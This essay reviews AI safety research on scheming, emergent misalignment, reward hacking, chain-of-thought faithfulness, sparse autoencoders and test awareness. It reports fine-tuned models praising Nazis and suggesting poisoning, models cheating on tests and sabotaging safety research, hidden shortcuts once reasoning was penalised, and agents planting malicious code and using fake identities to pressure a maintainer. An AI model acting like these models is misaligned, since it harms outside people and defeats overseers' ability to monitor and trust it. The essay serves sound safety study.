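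The assumption has been refined. Developers can convey ordinary human values to a machine well enough for everyday use, and current language models bear little resemblance to the literal-minded genie. No one has tested whether a much more capable system would care about those values. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's newer argument, which predicts that trained systems will have alien preferences, for offering no theory that data could refute.

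The original assumption lasted partly because nobody could test it before good language models existed. People also extended an argument about hand-written goals to systems that learn from human text. Optimists rely on a proxy measure if they treat a model's answers about values as evidence of what it will do.

### Counting possible goals

A schemer is an AI system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the reasons for expecting training to produce one. Many depend on a counting argument. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps it gain the freedom to pursue that goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, the argument goes, so training will probably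 produce a schemer.

Carlsmith described this strict version but put more weight on a "hazy" one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless something about training rules it out. Carlsmith called this argument "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers (counting from 0000) and 19,999 possible sums. One experiment trained a network on 992 of these problems. The number of functions that fit those examples is 19,999 multiplied by itself more than 99 million times, and nearly all of them would get a new sum right only about once in 19,999 attempts. Yet trained networks do learn to add, just as networks with more parameters than examples often do well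 on new data.

Networks can fit the training data and fail on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found such networks by rewarding them for poor performance on separate data. Some were close to the network that ordinary training reached, but they scored below 53% on new data, compared with 98.5% for the ordinary network and 50% for guessing. Training evidently reaches some solutions more readily than others, however many of each there are.

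A further problem is that the result of a count depends on what one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that this line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one draws it:

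- One in three, if one picks both ends at random on the circle.
- One in two, if one picks a random radius, then a random point on it, and draws the line through that point at right angles to the radius.
- One in four, if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Each method treats something different as equally likely. Someone who counts an AI system's possible goals also has to choose what to treat as equally likely, without knowing whether training fits that choice.

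Defenders of the argument, including the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, answer that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's parameters, and that more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one. Suppose a network has room for a 20-bit program. A rule for addition that takes 8 bits leaves 12 free, so 2¹², or 4,096, settings produce it. A table of memorised answers that takes 18 bits leaves only 2 free, so 4 settings produce it. By this count, the network should learn to add rather than memorise the answers.

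This kind of count can still favour schemers. If the intended goal takes 12 bits, 256 settings produce it. If a hundred unintended goals also take 12 bits each, together they have 25,600 settings, or 99% of the total. But the argument works only if all hundred goals would survive training, which requires a system that already understands its situation well enough to fake good behaviour. Byrnes concedes that without this ability, the argument provides negligible evidence.

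The result of a weighted count also depends mostly on the weights. One reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. Many strange rules would have fitted the new examples too, but the agent learned the intended one.

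The game agent was not aware that it was in training, though, and a schemer would have collected the coin wherever it was. The main weakness in the comparison with overfitting is that an overfitted network fails on new test data, so developers notice and reject it, but a schemer would pass any test that it recognised as one. Evidence that networks generalise well comes from their behaviour, so it cannot distinguish honest models from schemers, since both would behave well in tests.

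Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate part of a network that training could fill with any content. They think a trained model has many context-dependent habits, some of which people then describe as a goal. If so, counting goals makes little sense. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure is too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming does not provide evidence against scheming. One of their direct reasons to doubt scheming was that it needs long chains of reasoning, which would be hard to carry out in shallow networks, but models can now write such chains out before they answer.

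A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* objected that, however one counts, only a tiny share of possible minds would be friendly to people. The author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet intelligent animals with legs are common because evolution favours legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to design training that favours safe goals as reliably.

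The strict counting argument has been overturned because its method makes false predictions about ordinary networks. Those who used it also overlooked contrary evidence from 2016, when experiments showed that networks able to fit random labels could still generalise well. The hazy version is untested because it concerns systems that can plan around their own training. Pessimists extrapolate from reasoning about abstract programs to neural networks, while optimists extrapolate from results on simple networks to systems that might know they are in training.

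### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of examples for a special task. They have generally assumed that narrow training has narrow effects, so that a model trained to write code differently will behave much as before in other conversations. This was more a working assumption than a stated theory, and it mostly suited optimists because it implied that flaws in a small dataset would do only limited damage.

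Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found an exception in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected. But it also wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

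The model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. In a talk, Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, who led the work with Betley, described three comparison models:

- One trained on secure code, which showed essentially no misalignment.
- One trained on insecure code that users had asked for, for instance to teach a class, which also showed essentially none.
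- One trained to accept harmful requests, which behaved quite differently. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless questions.

In the second comparison, the model learned to write flawed code without becoming malicious, so the malice apparently depended on the flawed code deceiving the user.

Before publication, Betley and colleagues also measured how surprising their results were. They gave researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked them how expected each one was. Their announcement, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), says that researchers found the real results "highly surprising". The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* adds that the respondents were AI safety researchers and that the discovery was an accident. The survey is unusually good evidence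 of what people believed, because the respondents answered before hindsight could affect them.

A partial warning came in 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the examples were harmless. But they did not show that training on code could make a model express hatred of people.

### Why bad code might make a model malicious

Evans suggested that a helpful assistant is unlikely to write insecure code without saying that it is insecure, but a malicious one is likely to. Each training example therefore makes the assistant slightly more malicious. It could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but the examples don't reward it for staying helpful elsewhere.

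A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a helpful assistant would write hidden security flaws 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50, and four examples multiply them by more than 6 million. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the example leaves the odds unchanged. Real training moves a model much more gradually, and Evans found that misalignment grew steadily during training. The calculation also leaves out assistants that are merely careless, which would write flawed code too.

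In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and tested the 1,000 with the most relevant changes. Of the ten that affected misalignment most, the strongest was a feature they called a "toxic persona", which responded to text associated with immoral characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

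They also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high score, or reward. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

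These experiments made the persona explanation popular. It has better support than the early explanations of batch normalization had, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the behaviour change. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended it to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to those features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

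The same month, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disputed the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the average fine-tuning example. The fine-tuned models tended to give more malicious answers to closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. Models that had only been told to play an evil character did not show this pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than switch on a persona.

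The correlation is less precise than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring questions before calculating it, which removes much of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the result for the best-performing layer of each network. However, many other layers showed the pattern too, and the original models had almost no correlation (−0.07).

Li and colleagues also found that the form of the training data affects misalignment. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. They also tested an earlier claim that different datasets push a model in nearly the same internal direction. The directions were very similar for models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).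 Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious persona that appears mainly when questions resemble the training examples. Evans had already found more misalignment when questions were formatted like the coding tasks. But Li and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a single persona or direction explaining every case.

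Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers, explaining 20% to 50% of the variation. Another of their results complicates the original comparison between good and bad data. Fine-tuning models on human answers to chemistry questions from a website caused some broad misalignment even when the answers were the most upvoted ones, though less than when they were the most downvoted. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

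Some results about how models recover have not held up. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. As few as 40 good examples made it behave well, and further bad advice seemed to have little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, further bad advice made the model misaligned again. They tested only one base model, so this does not refute Wang and colleagues' result with 200 examples, but it is a reason to repeat that experiment with answers of similar length.

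The assumption that narrow training has narrow effects no longer holds as a general rule. Many narrow datasets, including secure code, do have mostly narrow effects, but developers can no longer take this for granted. The assumption survived because tests of the fine-tuned task served as a proxy for behavior in other conversations, which they do not measure, and because the anomaly from 2023 was ignored. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples is cheap, so cost did not prevent an earlier discovery. Many studies that try to explain the broader effects now reuse the same small set of questions, the same artificial datasets and another language model as judge, so their agreement is not fully independent.

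### Reward as a goal

A different worry about reinforcement learning is that a model will learn to pursue the reward itself. A capable enough model might then take control of the computer that calculates its reward instead of doing its work. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against assuming that models will pursue reward. Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward over the pizza.

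Turner's argument is that reward acts on an agent from outside. It strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action, and these need not include any thought about reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the average push towards an action is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a model can do its task, do nothing, or tamper with the scoring system. It does the task half the time, and the rest depends on how often it thinks of tampering:

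| Action | Reward | Push if the model tampers one time in a million | Push if the model tampers 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Tamper | 10 | +0.00001 | +0.45 |

When tampering is very rare, training strengthens doing the task about 25,000 times as much as it strengthens tampering, even though tampering earns ten times the reward. The model may become reliable at the task and stop exploring before it discovers tampering. But if it already tampers 5% of the time, training strongly favours tampering. Turner's argument is therefore most convincing for agents that are unlikely to discover ways to cheat by chance. It is less convincing for language models, which can read about cheating and reason about how somebody might be grading them.

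In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that strengthen rewarded actions directly. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern, the advocate of scaling, had objected that many other methods do optimise for reward. One example is a chess program that chooses each move by searching for the one with the highest expected score.

Since then, models have often cheated on their training tasks, for instance by writing a program that returns the answers a test expects instead of solving the problem. Turner replies that this differs from having reward as a goal. The model has learned an unintended way to pass the test, and its goal may not be the number that training assigns. The distinction is fair, but the 2022 definition covered agents without an internal representation of reward. A model would come close to meeting that definition if it could solve the problem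 but reliably chose to cheat whenever only cheating was rewarded.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. When the instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. This resembles the comparison in which users asked for insecure code. Wang and colleagues had found a weaker effect, with more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

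These results support Turner's view that reward shapes a model's character in ways beyond making it seek reward. They offer little reason for optimism, however, because a deceptive model is dangerous whether or not it seeks reward.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reported more direct evidence that models think about training. GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally considered how its actions might shape later models. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced and become more common, and it took this into account in its decision. The researchers had not tried to produce this behaviour, and the tests did not mention training.

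GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model that sought only reward would have no reason to do this, so the finding fits Turner's view in one respect. But a schemer would need the same reasoning to preserve bad goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about how the model would be graded. They base this on reading many transcripts, not on an experiment that changed the training.

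Real incidents are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Either a goal of finishing the task or a goal of getting a high score could have led a model to do this.

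In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. Forbes Australia reported the concern that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. His warning is a forecast, not a new test of models' goals. Models that learn to deceive the people who grade them could be enough to create this risk, even if they do not pursue reward for its own sake.

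Turner's claim that reward does not automatically become a model's goal still holds, but the argument for it covers fewer training methods than the title might suggest, and it is weaker for models that know how developers train and grade them. No one has tested whether any current model seeks reward in Turner's sense. Cheating is only a proxy for reward-seeking. A better test would repeatedly offer a model a choice between reward and a finished task throughout training, which is difficult because few people outside the companies can see a training run. Højmark and Newman urge developers who find reward-seeking reasoning during training to disclose it publicly.

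## Assumptions about how an AI system's reasoning and safety can be checked, 2022–2026

Nobody can observe a model's goals directly, so developers look for indirect signs of trouble. They read the model's written reasoning, split its internal activity into features, watch how it behaves in tests and compare its scores on safety benchmarks. Each check relies on an assumption about what the evidence shows, and later experiments have weakened all four assumptions.

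### Written reasoning and the hint experiments

In 2022 researchers found that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. The steps read like a record of how the model reached its answer, so people hoped to catch faulty logic or bad intentions by reading them. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what influenced the answer.

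Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer. In one experiment, they showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always A, followed by a new question. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the experiment with showing that such omissions were more than occasional lapses.

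By 2025 developers were training models specifically to reason at length, and Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked each model a question, then asked it again with one of six kinds of hint pointing to a different answer, such as a user's opinion or a note in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. By Young's account, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was also longer than the faithful reasoning, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

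Other models acknowledge hints much more often. Young gave 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint to 12 openly available models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the time. In those cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with one another barely more often than chance. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), rewording the instructions to the model that judged the answers also changed the rates, but by similar amounts for all models. The paper's main finding, that reasoning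 models mentioned the hints more often than older models did, is therefore more reliable than its percentages.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) defends written reasoning against these experiments. A model's answer depends on billions of arithmetic operations, and any readable account has to leave most of them out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

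They first repeated the hint experiment on three small models, and the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. In those cases, they then replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had evidently contributed to those answers. For example, a hint that C is right might lead a model to write arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C. The text would be part of the real cause, but it would still leave out why the model had argued for C, which is what someone reading the reasoning to detect bias needs to know.

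Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that single attempts are incomplete. But repeated attempts would produce a high figure even if mentions were rare. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

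1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A person monitoring the model sees only the attempt that led to the action, and in this example that attempt would omit the hint 87% of the time. The other two kinds of hint, metadata and a visual pattern, hardly ever appeared, no matter how many attempts the models made.

### Monitoring reasoning while it lasts

A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers should monitor this reasoning because models may be unable to do some dangerous tasks without it.

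Korbak and colleagues base their argument on how a transformer works. It produces each token by passing activity through a fixed number of layers, and a late layer's result can return to an early layer only through the text the model has written. If a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step, it can do at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write something down, but by writing 1,000 tokens it can chain together up to 100,000. A model that needs a long plan to carry out a cyberattack would therefore have to write down some of that plan. Korbak and colleagues add that misbehaving models often write phrases such as "Let's hack", even when they may not need to.

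This is a good reply to the hint experiments, because a model can answer most multiple-choice questions with little reasoning and so rarely has to mention a hint. The experiments tested nothing close to serious misconduct, so pessimists are wrong to conclude from them that a model's reasoning is useless for catching it. But Korbak and colleagues concede that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety, that some harmful acts need little reasoning, and that models might learn to disguise their plans.

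They warned too that changes in training could make reasoning less informative, and Google ran into one of these by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. The report's figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, show what happened during training:

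- Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought cheating was declining. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, but it matches the effect Korbak and colleagues had predicted. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

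New model designs may also reduce the need to write out reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reprints a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which generally means sending activity through the same layers several times before writing a token. With ten passes, the 100-layer model above could do 1,000 steps in a row without writing anything. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), OpenAI later found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, of Anthropic, adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

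Evidence has overturned the general claim that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. People who still relied on that claim after 2023 overlooked contrary evidence that had already been published, and they assumed that a convincing explanation was a true one. The narrower claim that reading the reasoning catches some misconduct has good support, though perhaps less for the newest models. The critics' evidence also has a weakness, because their agreement is not fully independent. Young copied the six hints from Chen and colleagues, and Zaman and Srivastava used similar ones. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning directly on whether people can follow it and how much of the necessary argument it includes, but describes efficient measurement as an open problem.

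### What a sparse autoencoder learns

If a model's written reasoning leaves out something important, developers can look for it in the model's internal activity. Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, which researchers usually attribute to superposition. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate these mixed responses.

For each input, the autoencoder takes a layer's activity, x, and computes a long list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the activity as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

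loss = (size of x − rebuilt x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hope that the few features left active on each input are the ones the model itself uses.

The formula does not guarantee this. Suppose a model stores "red" and "square" as two directions at right angles, and a picture of a red square activates each with strength 1. An autoencoder that has learned these two features reconstructs the activity perfectly, with a total strength of 2. A second autoencoder has also learned a "red square" feature, whose direction lies halfway between the two. It reconstructs the activity equally well using that feature alone, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If red squares are common and the autoencoder has room for another feature,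 training favours "red square", even though the model has no such feature.

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the activity of 512 units in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features. Many responded to something easy to describe, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. A year later another Anthropic group, led by Adly Templeton, found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

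That experiment showed that the feature affected what the model wrote, but not that it was one of the model's own basic parts, since strengthening the made-up "red square" direction would also make a model produce more red squares.

Sparse autoencoders also reproduced a model's activity less accurately than it seemed. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activity with an autoencoder's version usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Most papers reported the damage as a rise in loss, which can look small even when the damage is large. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising Chinchilla's loss by 0.1, or about 5%, would cancel the benefit of roughly 94% of its training compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting loss to compute is hard to do properly and that sparse autoencoders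 might be useful anyway, but he added that researchers did not know how to judge their quality.

### Baselines, random networks and repeated runs

In 2025 several groups tested sparse autoencoders more strictly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity with linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers. Probes trained on the raw activity worked better than probes trained on autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request missing from the training examples. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including under conditions that should have favoured autoencoders, such as very few examples or wrong labels. They found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage.

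Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Researchers often judge a feature by having a language model describe it and checking whether the description predicts when the feature is active. On this test, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so a feature that passes the test is not necessarily something the model learned. Some of the features may reflect the text itself, since the same word produces similar activity each time it enters any network.

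Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, around 30% of the features were shared between runs. The runs should have matched if the model had a single list of true features and the method found all of them. Each run may instead find part of a longer list, since two random selections of 131,000 features from a list of about 440,000 would overlap by 30%. In that case, no single run could give a complete account of what the layer represents.

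The random-network test had a precedent in work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Some methods' maps changed as they should have, but other methods, including the popular guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. These maps could not be showing what the network had learned. They mostly traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. People had found them convincing because the outlines matched what a person would look at.

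The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that these comparisons leave out their main strength, the ability to find features nobody thought to look for. A linear probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect. Sparse autoencoders turned up a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, for example, and that feature's effect on the model's behaviour is much better evidence than a readable description of it.

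Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the reason for using them at all. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, which came largely from an image network called InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. On this view, researchers should study the units directly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* rightly calls the work controversial. Cammarata presents the view as a working hypothesis, and the experiments with random networks are a reason not to rely too much on how readable a unit seems.

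The assumption that sparse autoencoders find a model's true features has lost its support, although researchers still use them to suggest hypotheses. The assumption lasted partly because researchers judged features by two proxies, how well they reconstructed the model's activity and how easily people could describe them. Researchers also cited superposition to explain why the method should work, but had not tested that explanation. The correction came within two years of the first prominent results, and some of the method's developers carried out the tests.

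The large interpretability teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing networks completely to safety work that could produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. One reason was Anthropic's greater need to know what its models had been "thinking" when they misbehaved.

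One newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a piece of activity and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so this method also relies on a proxy. Its developers checked their main examples using independent techniques. Lindsey says such tools already support monitoring at Anthropic but are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

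### Models that recognise tests

Developers also assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. This is reasonable if the model can't tell the two apart. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues checked whether models can by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asking which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it notices them unprompted and acts on it.

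OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence of the second kind the same year. They trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written rules against deception, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested. The researchers edited its reasoning to add or remove such remarks and found that believing it was being tested made the model less likely to break the rules. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests.

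To see how large this effect could be, suppose a model breaks the rules in 20% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests, and never mistakes real use for a test.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rule-breaking in tests | Rule-breaking in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.1% | 20% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 20% |

A developer who watched only the middle column would think the model was becoming much safer, although its behavior in use had not changed.

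Counting how often a model mentions tests will miss cases where it believes it is being tested but does not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this unstated belief in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity before Anthropic released the model. One remedy is to suppress the activity associated with tests and see whether the model behaves worse. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes such work on a Claude Sonnet model, where steering the activity in one direction worked better than more complicated methods.

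### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen models behave both well and badly in its tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case. In its summary of the work, AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's methods might not catch this.

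In July 2026, during AISI's tests of computer security skills, AI agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. They also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). This does not contradict the earlier result, because the tasks were different.

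The incident also left an unusually clear record of the testers' assumptions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people outside the test. It told Cyber Daily that it had not been clear "such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". AISI had also set the tasks up wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution. It thought this had pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

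Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation in October 2026. AISI's, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario with Claude Mythos 5 to test whether the models' taking it for an exercise could explain the attacks. Telling the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful, so its stated views were a poor guide to its conduct. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. As in the table, those two facts alone don't show how much their conduct in use had improved.

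Tests can still reveal serious problems, even if a model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A model has little to gain by behaving worse in a test than in use, so a bad result is more informative than a good one.

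The assumption that a model's good behavior in tests predicts good behavior in use has been refined. Test behavior is fair evidence when the model has no sign that it is being tested, and much weaker evidence otherwise. Developers kept relying on the assumption partly because tests are a convenient proxy, and partly because comparing them with real use is difficult. That comparison requires records of real use, which few people outside the companies can see.

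### Safety benchmarks and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. If so, a company could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and present a general improvement as progress in safety.

To check, they gave 26 chat models a single ability score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the weighted combination of results that best separates the models, and it captured 70.8% of the variation among them. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed:

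correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / n(n² − 1)

With five models, identical rankings give a correlation of 1, or 100%. If two neighbouring models swap places, two ranks each change by 1, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

These are the results for two benchmarks that people had used to measure alignment with human preferences:

| Benchmark | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
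|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation with one another of 67.5%. MT-Bench, used as a measure of alignment, therefore correlated with ability about as strongly as a typical ability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations with ability for many other safety benchmarks, though not all, and they could not reliably predict which correlations would be high.

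The estimates are rough because they come from only 26 models. For a measured correlation of 62%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. The correlation also doesn't show what caused the scores to rise. The companies that train the most capable models might also do the most safety training, in which case both scores would rise together even if the benchmark measured safety well.

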